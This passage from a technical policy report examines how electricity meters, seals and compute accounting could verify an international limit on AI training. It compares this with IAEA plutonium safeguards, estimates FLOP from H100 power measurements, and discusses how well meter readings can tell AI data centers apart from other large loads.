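| Accuracy class | Largest error at 100 MW | H100s that would draw as much, with cooling |
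|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 kW | 62 |
| 0.2 | 200 kW | 125 |
| 0.5 | 500 kW | 312 |

A 16-chip cluster draws about 26 kW, or 0.026% of the campus's load. The best class of meter allows an error nearly four times as large, and a class 0.2 meter nearly eight times, so an electricity balance at this scale cannot enforce a 16-chip threshold.

In the June example, the class 0.2 meters at the two ends could be wrong by about 119 and 118 MWh, and a 10% error in the losses would add 30 MWh. If all three errors were in the same direction, they would total 267 MWh. If they are independent, a more realistic figure is 170 MWh, the square root of the sum of their squares. The residual of 130 MWh is below both figures, so the inspector has no grounds for a complaint. But 1,000 H100s connected between the two sets of meters would have used about 1,150 MWh in June, which no plausible combination of errors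 would explain.

The accuracy class covers only the meter itself. A meter cannot connect directly to a line carrying 100 MW, so engineers install instrument transformers to reduce the current and voltage to levels it can handle. These transformers add further error. Elexon required meters and instrument transformers of about class 0.2 on the largest circuits but allowed an error of up to 0.5% for the whole installation, or 500 kW for the campus. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017) applied the same limit to large circuits on a private network, so a verification agreement could reasonably hold a data center's own main meters to the utility's standard.

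A meter's percentage error grows when a line carries little power, but the error in kilowatts is still small. The British code allowed an error of 1.5% when the current was between 1% and 5% of the rated level. If the campus had shut down its computers and was drawing 2 MW for lighting and pumps, the permitted error would be 30 kW, or about what 19 H100s draw. Meters are therefore much better at confirming that a large site has shut down than at detecting extra load at a busy one.

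Collecting more readings reduces only some measurement errors. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, from systematic error, which stays the same each time. A badly calibrated meter has a systematic error, so a year of readings is no more accurate than a day of them. For a constant 100 MW load, a 0.2% error comes to 1,752 MWh over a year. That is nearly four times the electricity needed for a training run at the draft superintelligence agreement's 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

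Inspectors can learn a constant error and look for changes in it. If the substation meter always reads 0.15% above the campus meter after accounting for losses, a sudden change to 0.25% is informative, even though both figures are within the class limit. Parshall found evidence for this in data from the California Institute of Technology campus, where two class 0.5 meters on either side of a transformer agreed to about 0.02% of the load. At 100 MW, 0.02% is 20 kW, less than a 16-chip cluster draws.

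The Caltech result is weak evidence of what to expect at a large data center, because it came from one pair of meters and a load of only about 1 MW. The method also detects only changes, so a cluster already running when inspectors took their first readings would look like part of the meters' normal disagreement.

Inspectors must also decide how unusual a residual must be before they act on it. The IAEA typically uses a threshold of two or three standard deviations. If a verifier balanced 1,000 honest sites each month and investigated every residual beyond two standard deviations, it would open about 45 needless investigations a month. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce that to about three, but the verifier would miss more real losses. Adding up the residuals over several months helps, since a small gap that always has the same sign deserves attention even if no single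 month stands out.

### The same problem at a plutonium plant

Rokkasho is a real example of a plant where the measurement error in an annual balance exceeds a significant quantity. Its design allows it to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports an estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of the smallest loss that an annual balance there could reliably detect. The formula, which the IAEA once used itself, is

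E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative measurement error and A is the plutonium that passes through between inventories. The factor 3.29 gives a 95% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With an error of 1%, Miller's answer was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

If inspectors treat the class 0.2 limit as two standard deviations (σ = 0.1%), the same formula gives 329 kW for the 100 MW campus. That is enough to power about 205 H100s, or 13 times the 16-chip threshold. By this measure the electricity meter does better than the plutonium balance, although the comparison ignores instrument transformers and losses.

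Lyman, who was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of reprocessing, but specialists who worked on safeguards for such plants accept his main point. Ehinger and Johnson write that the available measurements were always known to be too insensitive to detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial plant. The IAEA responded by adding other kinds of evidence. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) describes automatic monitoring of the liquid in 92 vessels, about 70 surveillance cameras, an on-site laboratory and inspectors present at all times. The IAEA also draws up a balance every seven to ten days.

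Frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through in each period. Miller's figures imply about 7,500 kg a year, or roughly 200 kg in ten days. One percent of that is 2 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would therefore stand out, provided inspectors can measure what is still inside the equipment, but a loss spread over the year might not.

Shorter balance periods make a single unrecorded load easier to detect. In a 30-day month at 100 MW, a 0.2% error is 144 MWh, so an unrecorded load of 450 MWh would be visible in that month's balance. In a yearly balance, the same load would be hidden because it is smaller than the annual error of 1,752 MWh. Shorter periods don't help inspectors detect a cluster that draws a steady 26 kW, because it is the same small share of the load in an hour as in a year.

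Discrepancies at plutonium plants have also taken a long time to resolve. By January 2003, Japan's older Tokai reprocessing plant had measured a total of 206 kg less plutonium than reactors were thought to have shipped to it. Japan later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay and reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, though Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures so precisely. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. At a nearby fuel factory, a dispute over 69 kg of plutonium ended only after the operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment.

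No one can recover a past month's electricity use from the equipment, but inspectors can test a suspect meter in a laboratory. If it reads 0.3% low there, it probably read low that month too, and they can correct the old figures. An agreement should say in advance who tests the meter and how soon, and require the utility to keep its detailed readings until the question is settled.

### When the records themselves are false

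So far the example has assumed that the meter readings contain errors but have not been falsified. The IAEA treats falsified records as a separate problem. An operator who removes nuclear material may keep accurate records and hope that the loss passes for measurement error, but a large enough loss will show up in the material balance. If the operator instead falsifies the records to show that the material is still there, the balance closes, and inspectors can discover the loss only by taking their own measurements. The Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) therefore describes two tasks: judging a state's accounts against the expected uncertainty, and checking its declarations with independent measurements.

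The utility's commercial interest gives some protection against a data center operator who falsifies records, but not against a state that orders the utility and the grid operator to change their figures together. If the substation and campus readings are both lowered by the same amount, the residual does not change. Comparing more records makes such falsification harder, since the energy also appears in the readings of other lines at the substation and in the output of power stations. The IAEA once relied on a similar argument at a small German reprocessing plant, where inspectors copied readings from the paper chart recorders of 25 tanks. The operator owned the recorders, but Ehinger and Johnson judged that falsifying so many of them consistently would have taken great effort. Digital records in one central database offer less protection, because one person with the right access may be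 able to change them all.

Inspectors should also be suspicious if the residual is almost zero every month. Meters drift and loss estimates are rough, so such a close balance may mean that somebody calculated one column from the other.

Economists have faced the same difficulty with national statistics. Wasil and colleagues cite a Chinese precedent from Owyang and Shell (2017), in which energy figures suggested that reported economic growth was too high. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

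Electricity was a useful check partly because officials at first had less reason to falsify it than to falsify output. But in 2012 the New York Times reported, citing power industry executives, that local officials had pressed power plant managers to hide how far demand had fallen. An AI agreement would create the same incentive, because once electricity records count as evidence, a government breaking the agreement has a reason to alter them.

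Comparing China's economic growth with its growth in electricity use is also a looser check than comparing meter readings at a data center. An economy that moves from steel to services can grow while using less electricity per unit of output, so the two growth rates can differ even when both are reported accurately. At a data center, the substation and campus meters measure the same electricity, so their readings should agree apart from losses and meter error.

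### What independent meters would require

The cheapest remedy is to compare records from both ends of a line, as in the June balance. This works when the ends belong to parties who would not collude, such as a private supplier and its private customer, or two countries connected by the line. Where one state company owns both ends, the comparison still catches mistakes but offers little protection against falsification.

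A second meter at the same point is no substitute for an independent one. Elexon requires a main meter and a check meter on each large circuit, with separate current transformers and duplicate data recorders. The industry installs the check meter to protect against a breakdown, and it does that well. But the two meters may share an owner. They may also share a voltage transformer, and Elexon warns in its code that one blown fuse there could give both meters the wrong voltage.

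The next step is to use seals, which show whether someone has opened an enclosure. Some IAEA seals are loops of wire or fiber-optic cable with a unique identity, while others have battery-powered electronics that log each opening. To rely on a seal, inspectors have to assume that the meter was accurate when they sealed it and that no cable bypasses it. They would therefore test the meter first, then seal its case, the instrument transformers, and the wiring between the transformers and the meter.

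The meter's settings would also need protection. A meter multiplies what it senses by the ratio of its instrument transformers, so a wrong ratio gives a wrong reading without any physical tampering. The British code requires different passwords for reading data, correcting the clock and changing such settings, and some changes may require breaking a seal. A verifier could ask to hold the highest-level password jointly with the utility, so that neither could recalibrate the meter alone.

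The verifier can also install its own meter. This removes the need to trust the utility, but the host state has to let inspectors in and allow them to choose the measuring point. The host also has to trust the device. A meter that samples quickly may reveal when a company is training a model, so the state would want to examine the hardware and limit it to, say, half-hourly totals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes analog sensors such as power meters as one of six layers of verification, and calls for all sides to vet them thoroughly. It lists suitable sensors among the things that engineers still have to develop or identify. A meter at the site boundary is probably the easiest of these sensors to provide, since utilities have bought accurate ones for years, but rival governments have not yet inspected and accepted one.

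Sharing the operator's instruments proved difficult and expensive at Rokkasho, where an international group of experts had recommended it to save money and space. Most of the shared systems had few features for proving that their data was genuine, and engineers had to add them later. Durst and colleagues mention the cost of retrofitting protected conduit for the cables, and found that inspectors had to visit equipment they could have managed remotely without the shared data system. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, although lack of space will always make some sharing necessary.

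The case for separate equipment is even stronger at a data center than at Rokkasho, because a data center needs only a few boundary meters, while Rokkasho needed more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems. The best time to install the equipment is during construction, when engineers are building the substation anyway.

Inspectors cannot stay beside every meter, so the meters have to send them readings remotely. The IAEA already uses unattended systems that do this. These systems encrypt the data and attach an authentication code, which lets the agency confirm that the data came from a particular instrument and that nobody has changed it. They also report on the condition of the equipment, so that the agency quickly learns of a fault or an attempt at tampering. Such a system depends on the secrecy of its cryptographic keys. It also depends on the wiring, because a sensor that measures only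 part of the current will send an authentic reading that is still wrong. Short-notice visits with a portable meter would help to catch that.

The order in which the parties exchange figures also matters. At Rokkasho, neither the operator nor the state should normally see the IAEA's data before the operator has submitted its declaration, so that the operator cannot adjust the declaration to match. This rule is less useful for electricity, because an operator with its own meter can guess what the verifier's meter shows. But it adds no burden and would expose careless falsification.

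These checks depend on the state letting inspectors in and repairing broken equipment. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards named full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator as the most important reason for their success, and Lyman argues that even an excellent system would probably fail in a hostile country. A verifier's meter in another country can lose its power supply or data link, sometimes by accident. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. For meters, the agreement could set how many days one may go without sending data before inspectors have the right to visit, and treat a refused visit as a breach whatever the electricity records show.

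## Converting electricity into an estimate of computation

The meters show that the campus used 59,000 MWh in June, within their margin of error. An AI agreement limits computation, however, so inspectors have to convert this energy into a number of floating-point operations. The calculation is short, but it requires five more numbers, none of which the utility has.

### The formula

The estimate starts with E, the energy in joules that crossed the property line (a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules). Dividing E by the PUE removes cooling and building losses, leaving the energy that reached the computing equipment. Multiplying the result by a, the share that went to AI servers, removes the energy used by ordinary servers, storage and network switches.

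The next step turns energy into running time. If a server has a power rating of R watts and draws a fraction p of it, one joule keeps it running for 1 / (p × R) seconds. If its peak speed is F FLOP/s and its work achieves a fraction u of that speed, it completes u × F operations in each second. The total computation, C, is therefore

C = (E / PUE) × a × (F / R) × (u / p)

F / R is the server's peak efficiency, in operations per joule. A 10.2 kW server with eight H100s has a combined peak of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which gives 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The last term, u / p, is the utilization divided by the fraction of rated power the server draws, since servers rarely draw their full rated power. If this server reaches 40% of its peak speed on 80% of its rated power, its efficiency is half of F / R, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour.

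| Factor | Current range | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.09 to 1.6 | The utility for the site total, inspectors with meters inside for the rest |
| AI share, a | 0 to about 88% | Inspectors inside the site |
| Peak efficiency, F / R | 0.78 trillion FLOP per joule (H100) to 1.5 trillion (newer liquid-cooled server) | Anyone who knows the type of chip |
| Utilization, u | Below 1% to about 90% | Someone who can examine or rerun the work |
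| Power fraction, p | 18% when idle, 76% to 83% when busy | Anyone with a meter on the server or rack |

The PUE figures come from very different sites. The research institute Epoch AI sizes AI data centers from satellite images and permits, and its *Methodology* cites a 2025 average of 1.09 for Google and an average of 1.44 for a wider sample of sites above 30 MW. Parshall uses 1.6 for a small cluster with ordinary air conditioning, which would be high for a modern campus. PUE also rises on hot days, so a verifier should use an average value with monthly energy and a higher one with peak power.

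Even in a building used only for AI, the AI share is at most about 88%, because network switches and management computers add about 14% to the power that the AI servers draw, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips themselves use only about 40% of a data center's total power at peak.

Peak efficiency is the easiest factor to look up because manufacturers publish it. But the speed Nvidia normally quotes applies only to a special kind of calculation and is twice what most work can use. A manufacturer could also misstate the figure to help its own government, so Baker and colleagues suggest testing chips against known ones, or taking samples apart and scanning their circuits.

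Utilization is the hardest factor to estimate. Baker and colleagues say it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill, and note that large training runs commonly reach about 50%. *From Chips to Grids*, a report by the European think tank interface, says that clusters shared by many customers typically run at 30% to 40%. It adds that Europe's reporting rules do not cover how intensively operators use their AI hardware.

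### A steady 100 MW

Suppose a verifier knows only that a campus draws a steady 100 MW, and assumes that all of its computing equipment is AI servers. An H100 in use draws about 1.0 kW, including its share of the server's power. One of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers draws about 0.53 kW per H100-equivalent, based on Parshall's figures. The table shows the resulting estimates of computation at 40% utilization.

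| Assumed equipment | PUE | H100-equivalents | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 1.6 | 62,500 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 servers | 1.1 | 91,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Newer liquid-cooled servers | 1.1 | 170,000 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. The campus would need 47 days to do that much computation using the figures in the first row of the table, and 17 days using those in the last. In every case, it would pass the draft superintelligence agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within half a day.

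Better cooling accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the table, and newer chips for a factor of 1.9. Utilization can matter far more. If the campus ran work that reached 4% of peak speed, every figure in the last column would be ten times too high. Among sites known to be training large models, the plausible range of utilization is perhaps 30% to 50%, a factor of 1.7, so the type of chip becomes the larger uncertainty. The type of chip is also the larger uncertainty if the agreement limits computing capacity, because capacity does not depend on utilization.

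A 10²⁴ FLOP training run on H100s would use 450 MWh under the drafters' assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed and the same allowance for cooling, it would use about 1,120 MWh.

A verifier who starts from the size of a data center's grid connection must also adjust the estimate downward, because data centers rarely use the full connection. According to Epoch AI, an AI data center's average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they request.

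The operator declared that the AI servers used 35,280 MWh in June, so the calculation no longer needs to adjust for PUE or the AI share. At 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour, the campus performed about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about half the computation of a frontier training run. This estimate depends on the operator's own meter readings and on a guess that utilization was 40%.

### What H100 servers draw in practice

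For years, researchers estimated the energy used in AI training by multiplying a chip's or server's rated power by its hours of use. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) tested this method on one server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They measured the server's power draw with the rack's meters while it trained an image classifier and a language model, and during a stress test designed to load every component.

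| Workload | Median power | Duration | Energy | Reported GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| Image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh | 36% |
| Image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh | 77% |
| Language model | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh | 93% |
| Stress test | 8.43 kW | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh | 100% |

The server never exceeded 8.48 kW, or 83% of its rating. The language model used 0.99 kW per chip, which supports the round figure of 1 kW. The last column shows the utilization reported by monitoring software, which is roughly the share of time the chips were busy. This differs from u in the formula, because a chip can be busy all day and still run at half its peak speed.

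The two image runs matter most to a verifier. They trained the same network on the same images for the same number of passes, so they needed about the same arithmetic. They differed only in batch size, the number of images processed before each model update. With small batches, the server drew 25% less power but worked 80% more slowly, so it used four times as much energy in all. A verifier who applied one figure for FLOP per joule to both runs would conclude that the slower run had done four times as much computing.

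Measurements from one server in a laboratory are weak evidence about a cluster of thousands. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the Brookhaven data with power records that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to an industry benchmark, for a total of 116,646 readings from nine workloads on one to 64 servers. The workload that used the most power averaged 7.79 kW per server, or 76% of the rating, and the average was no higher on larger clusters.

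They then fitted a curve that predicts a server's average power from the amount of arithmetic in each training step. The curve's energy estimates were off by about 11% on the workloads used to fit it, and by about 5% on four others. Multiplying hours by the server's rated power gave an average error of 37%, and using only the chips' rated power gave 27%.

A verifier who relies on the servers' rated power will undercount chips. Newkirk and colleagues describe a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days. Their curve predicts electricity use of 49 GWh (million kWh), while the servers' rating predicts 68 GWh. A verifier who read 49 GWh from the meter and assumed that every server drew its full rating would infer about 14,400 chips, about 5,600 too few.

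The curve predicts power from computation, but a verifier has to estimate computation from power. That is much harder, because power levels off once a server is busy. In the benchmark data, one language-model job did 41 times as much arithmetic per server in each step as another, yet the two drew almost the same power, 7.67 and 7.73 kW. Steps differ in length, so the first job was not necessarily 41 times faster. Still, a verifier can tell from a reading of 7.7 kW that a server is busy, but can tell very little about how much computation it is doing.

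All of this concerns the H100, a chip from 2022. The measurements cover far fewer chips than the tens of thousands in a frontier cluster, and the newer liquid-cooled estimate of 0.53 kW assumes the same draw of 80% of the manufacturer's rating. A verifier would want the Brookhaven experiment repeated on each new generation of chips, with the fans and pumps metered separately. An air-cooled server contains its own fans, so their electricity counts as computing. Liquid cooling moves some of that load to the building's pumps, which raises the PUE even if the chips do the same work.

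### Why power does not track operations

A chip uses power to do arithmetic, to move data in and out of memory, and to stay on. Only the arithmetic produces FLOP, and the share of power that goes to each use varies with the workload.

The Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW when idle, nearly a quarter of what it drew when training the language model. If all 6,000 AI servers on the campus were idle throughout June, they would use about 8,000 MWh. With its usual settings, the formula would convert that into 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times the draft agreement's training limit, even though the servers had done no computation. Idle power also affects national estimates. Smith and colleagues raised both the idle power and the utilization they assume for servers that run finished models. With the same number of servers, their projection of American data-center electricity use in 2030 rose by more than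 20%, from 649 to 782 billion kWh.

Newkirk and colleagues attribute the slow image run's low utilization to its small batches, which probably forced the chips to keep stopping to wait for data from memory. Programs that generate text often have to wait too, because the chip must read much of the model from memory for each new word. A server doing such work can draw substantial power while using only a small part of its peak speed.

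The estimate also depends on the chip's clock rate. Baker and colleagues point out that speed rises in proportion to the clock rate, while power rises faster. Slowing a chip down therefore gives fewer operations per second but, up to a point, more operations per joule. A verifier can't set a safe upper limit on computation from the published peak speed and power alone. Someone has to run the chip at several clock rates to find its most efficient setting.

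Of the factors that an electricity meter cannot detect at all, number format has the largest effect. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers are less precise, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses the 8-bit format, and operators may use 4-bit numbers to run finished models. Two operators could report the same electricity use and honestly declare operation counts that differ by a factor of two. An agreement has to state which format counts, and whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation or half of one.

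These effects partly cancel in ordinary use, because an owner who has paid for thousands of chips wants them to work efficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for this in the estimate by assuming that the owner gets as much useful work as possible from the available power and cooling. However, a company may have an honest reason to accept lower efficiency, such as giving its customers faster answers.

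### How a limit in megawatts ages

If an agreement sets a limit of 100 MW because that is enough to power 62,500 H100s, the limit will allow more computing each year as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a historical trend equivalent to efficiency doubling every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, as of November 2026, still puts the annual gain at roughly 40%.

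| Years after the limit is set | H100-equivalents on 100 MW | Limit that would still admit 62,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62,500 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 87,500 | 71 MW |
| 2 | 122,500 | 51 MW |
| 3 | 171,500 | 36 MW |

After three years, the same limit allows 2.7 times as much computing. The trend describes the best new chips, and the machines in use lag behind it. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server lasts five years, so a typical site will contain several generations of chips. A verifier setting a limit should still plan for the newest chips, since someone trying to get the most computing from a fixed power supply would buy those first.

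In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its earlier level while power rose by two thirds, so capacity per megawatt would be 2.7 times as high after only about two years, a faster increase than the general trend. Epoch AI calculates capacity partly from power and assumed chip efficiency, so the projection illustrates the trend but is not independent evidence for it.

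To account for improvements in chip efficiency, an agreement could set its limit in H100-equivalents and publish a conversion to megawatts each year. It could also lower the megawatt limit on a fixed schedule. This would avoid an annual negotiation, but the limit would become too loose if efficiency improved faster than expected, or too strict if it improved more slowly. A ban on developing better chips would also change the efficiency trend.

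Better algorithms raise a separate problem. If a developer trains an equally capable model with a third of the operations, electricity use falls by two thirds, but every factor in the formula stays the same. Parshall cites a current improvement of about threefold a year. At that pace, a given number of operations would achieve after three years what took 27 times as many at the start. With more efficient chips as well, 100 MW would then do the work of about 7,400 MW today.

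Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, and an agreement that restricted AI research would presumably slow that progress. Parshall uses a rate of 50% a year under such an agreement, which compounds to 3.4 times over three years. Even this lower figure is larger than the gain from chips. Algorithmic progress weakens a limit in FLOP as fast as one in megawatts, so converting accurately between the two does not solve this problem.

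A count of peak operations also misses some hardware improvements. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A verifier who tracked only electricity and peak speed would have missed much of the growth in capacity for running agents.

### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues propose a stricter use of these estimates that they call compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computing an operator's chips did in total, adds up the work the operator has declared, and checks that the declared work makes up nearly all of the total. If little is left over, the known chips cannot have run a large undeclared job. The method is similar to the electricity balance, except that nobody can directly measure either the total computing or the declared work.

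They chose to account for computing because AI chips are both bulky and specialized. Training data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up almost no space. Electricity also needs large equipment, but most of it has nothing to do with AI. They regard it as somewhat specialized in certain cases, such as a large data center with its own substation, and note that spreading the chips over many sites would weaken the connection to AI.

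One version of the method counts chip-hours. Meters on the equipment that distributes power to the servers show when each server is running. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilization)

The campus's 48,000 chips ran for 720 hours in June, or 34.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator truthfully declares 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work, done at 40% utilization. If the verifier believes that a competent operator could have reached 50%, it will attribute only 27.5 million chip-hours to this work. The other 7 million would have been enough for a dozen training runs at the draft agreement's limit, so the verifier would accuse an honest operator whose software was merely inefficient.

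Setting the achievable efficiency too low is the worse mistake for the verifier. If the verifier accepts 40% and the operator has secretly reached 50%, the declared work appears to account for all of the chips' time while a fifth of it goes to something else. Baker and colleagues would therefore set the figure high, using data from similar jobs and models of how each job should run. They suggest helping honest operators reach that efficiency, possibly with compensation, because the technical help could also be useful to a rival.

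Another version estimates operations from power. The verifier multiplies the chips' power at each moment by the operations they can do per joule, and adds up the results over the month. Since the chips' efficiency depends on their workload, temperature, cooling and wear, Baker and colleagues expect a power record to yield a "menu of options". The same record might correspond to one number of operations if the chips were training a model and another if they were answering users. The operator would then have to produce results that match one of the options.

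Repeated work complicates this version. During training, chips often recompute an intermediate result because that can be faster than storing it and fetching it later. The power record reflects these repeated operations, which the size of the finished job leaves out. If the chips did 6 × 10²⁵ operations in June and only 4.9 × 10²⁵ were unique, the verifier has to decide how much repetition to allow. An agreement could set a maximum ratio of total to unique operations, but banning repetition outright would make training considerably less efficient. Running a finished model normally involves no such repetition, so this version suits that work better.

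Baker and colleagues also describe a version that compares the pattern of power use with the declared job, which concerns telling different kinds of work apart.

All of these versions depend on the declared work being real. An operator could overstate it to account for chip-hours spent on undeclared work. The verifier would have to rerun random samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and check for duplicated jobs and needless calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same goal of showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, and warns that this is difficult to show with most ways of classifying work.

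A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the electricity used by cooling, switches and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip avoids this, but may require redesigning the server to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Metering each rack or server is a sensible compromise, since many operators already have these meters.

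Even good accounts will be too imprecise to enforce a low limit. One training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1,000 of the campus's chips working all month, is 2% of the computation the campus did in June, which is less than the 5% error of the best power model for H100 servers. Accounts with an error of 5% or 10% could be useful for the larger target that Baker and colleagues have in mind, the use of thousands of chips for several months.

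### Setting an upper limit and checking it against the chips

If inspectors have only the utility's figure of 58,970 MWh, they cannot rule out that the campus did no AI computing in June. The highest plausible estimate is 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times the estimate based on the full declaration. It uses the plausible value of each factor that yields the most computation, which means a PUE of 1.1, only AI servers, 0.53 kW per H100-equivalent and 50% utilization.

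The upper limit is still the more dependable number. Idle servers, poor software, wasteful cooling and old chips all reduce computing per kilowatt-hour, so even an inspector who knows nothing about them can be sure that they did not increase it. The inspector would need the correct value for every factor to claim that the campus did 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but can claim that it did less than 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP as long as no factor was better than assumed.

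To calculate the limit, a verifier has to know the best chip available and how efficiently someone could run it. Counting 8-bit operations would double the limit, and an unannounced chip with twice the efficiency would double it again. The verifier would therefore need to follow the chip industry closely and revise the figure at least once a year.

A declared list of chips narrows the range considerably. If inspectors confirm that the campus has 48,000 H100s and nothing newer, then at 50% utilization it cannot have exceeded 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in June, however much electricity it bought. That is about a third of the limit from electricity alone. Electricity use can then help show how much the chips ran. If the AI servers had used only 20,000 MWh, they could have performed at most about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In calculating this limit, the verifier should assume that idle servers used no power, because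 the owner could have switched them off.

The list and the electricity can also be checked against each other. Epoch AI does this routinely with public evidence. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, it had six figures for the power capacity of each building, some reported directly and others calculated from the cooling equipment or the chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Across all the sites it covers, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

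Inspectors with access to meters and a chip list can make a better estimate. The campus's 6,000 AI servers would use 8,000 MWh in a month if they sat idle. They would use 33,700 MWh at the average power of the most power-intensive workload that Newkirk and colleagues recorded, and 36,400 MWh under a continuous stress test. A declared figure well below 33,700 MWh would prove nothing, because chips can always do less work. A figure above 36,400 MWh would mean that something other than these servers was using some of the electricity.

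The declared 35,280 MWh falls between the two. No real job in the measurements kept an H100 server at 80% of its rating on average, although the declared figure is consistent with Parshall's rule of thumb that servers run at that level. The declaration exceeds the estimate for the most power-intensive job by 1,600 MWh, or 5%, which is enough to run about 2,300 more H100s all month. That gap is no larger than the power model's typical error, and the network switches alone could account for it if the operator's meters for the AI servers also cover them. The inspectors should first ask which equipment those meters cover, then count the chips if the switches are metered separately.

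## Telling AI work from other uses of electricity

A verifier who reads 100 MW on a meter could be looking at a factory, or at a data center that does no AI work. An agreement may also treat some kinds of AI work differently, for example by banning large training runs but allowing inference (running finished models for users). How well electricity readings can separate these uses depends mostly on how often the meter takes them.

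### Data centers and other large users

The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at about 10 to 25 MW and an AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. A load of 100 MW therefore rules out most ordinary data centers, but not heavy industry. An aluminum smelter runs day and night because the metal in its cells would solidify if the power stopped for long, and a chip factory also runs around the clock. Cold stores are smaller, and their compressors work harder in hot weather, but so does a data center's cooling equipment.

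Cryptocurrency mines are even harder to tell apart from AI data centers, since they are also buildings full of computers. Most Bitcoin mines use chips that can do only one kind of calculation and cannot train a model, but a meter outside the building can't show which chips are inside. *How to Catch a GPU* names cooling equipment as the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings, but that feature would be much less help in ruling out a mine than a paper mill.

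A utility can learn more about a customer from a short drop in grid voltage than from months of steady readings. Data centers have batteries and generators to protect their servers, and many switch to them when the voltage sags. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a power-line fault on 22 July 2026, after which about 3,800 MW of load on the PJM grid in the eastern United States moved to backup supply. A utility that sees a large customer's demand drop in this way has reason to suspect that the customer is running computers.

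The clue is not specific to AI, or even to data centers. Of the 32 large events of this type that the Texas grid operator has analyzed since 2023, 28 involved cryptocurrency mines. The same site can also respond differently from one dip to the next. A site in Virginia shed about a fifth of its load in one dip, then all of it in a slightly shallower dip that lasted 8 milliseconds longer.

Rapid changes in power are not unique to AI either, since electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, also draw power very unevenly. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, named AI training and arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause unwanted oscillations, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared AI data centers to steel mills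 because of their "very fast, very large ramps".

### How much data-center electricity goes to AI

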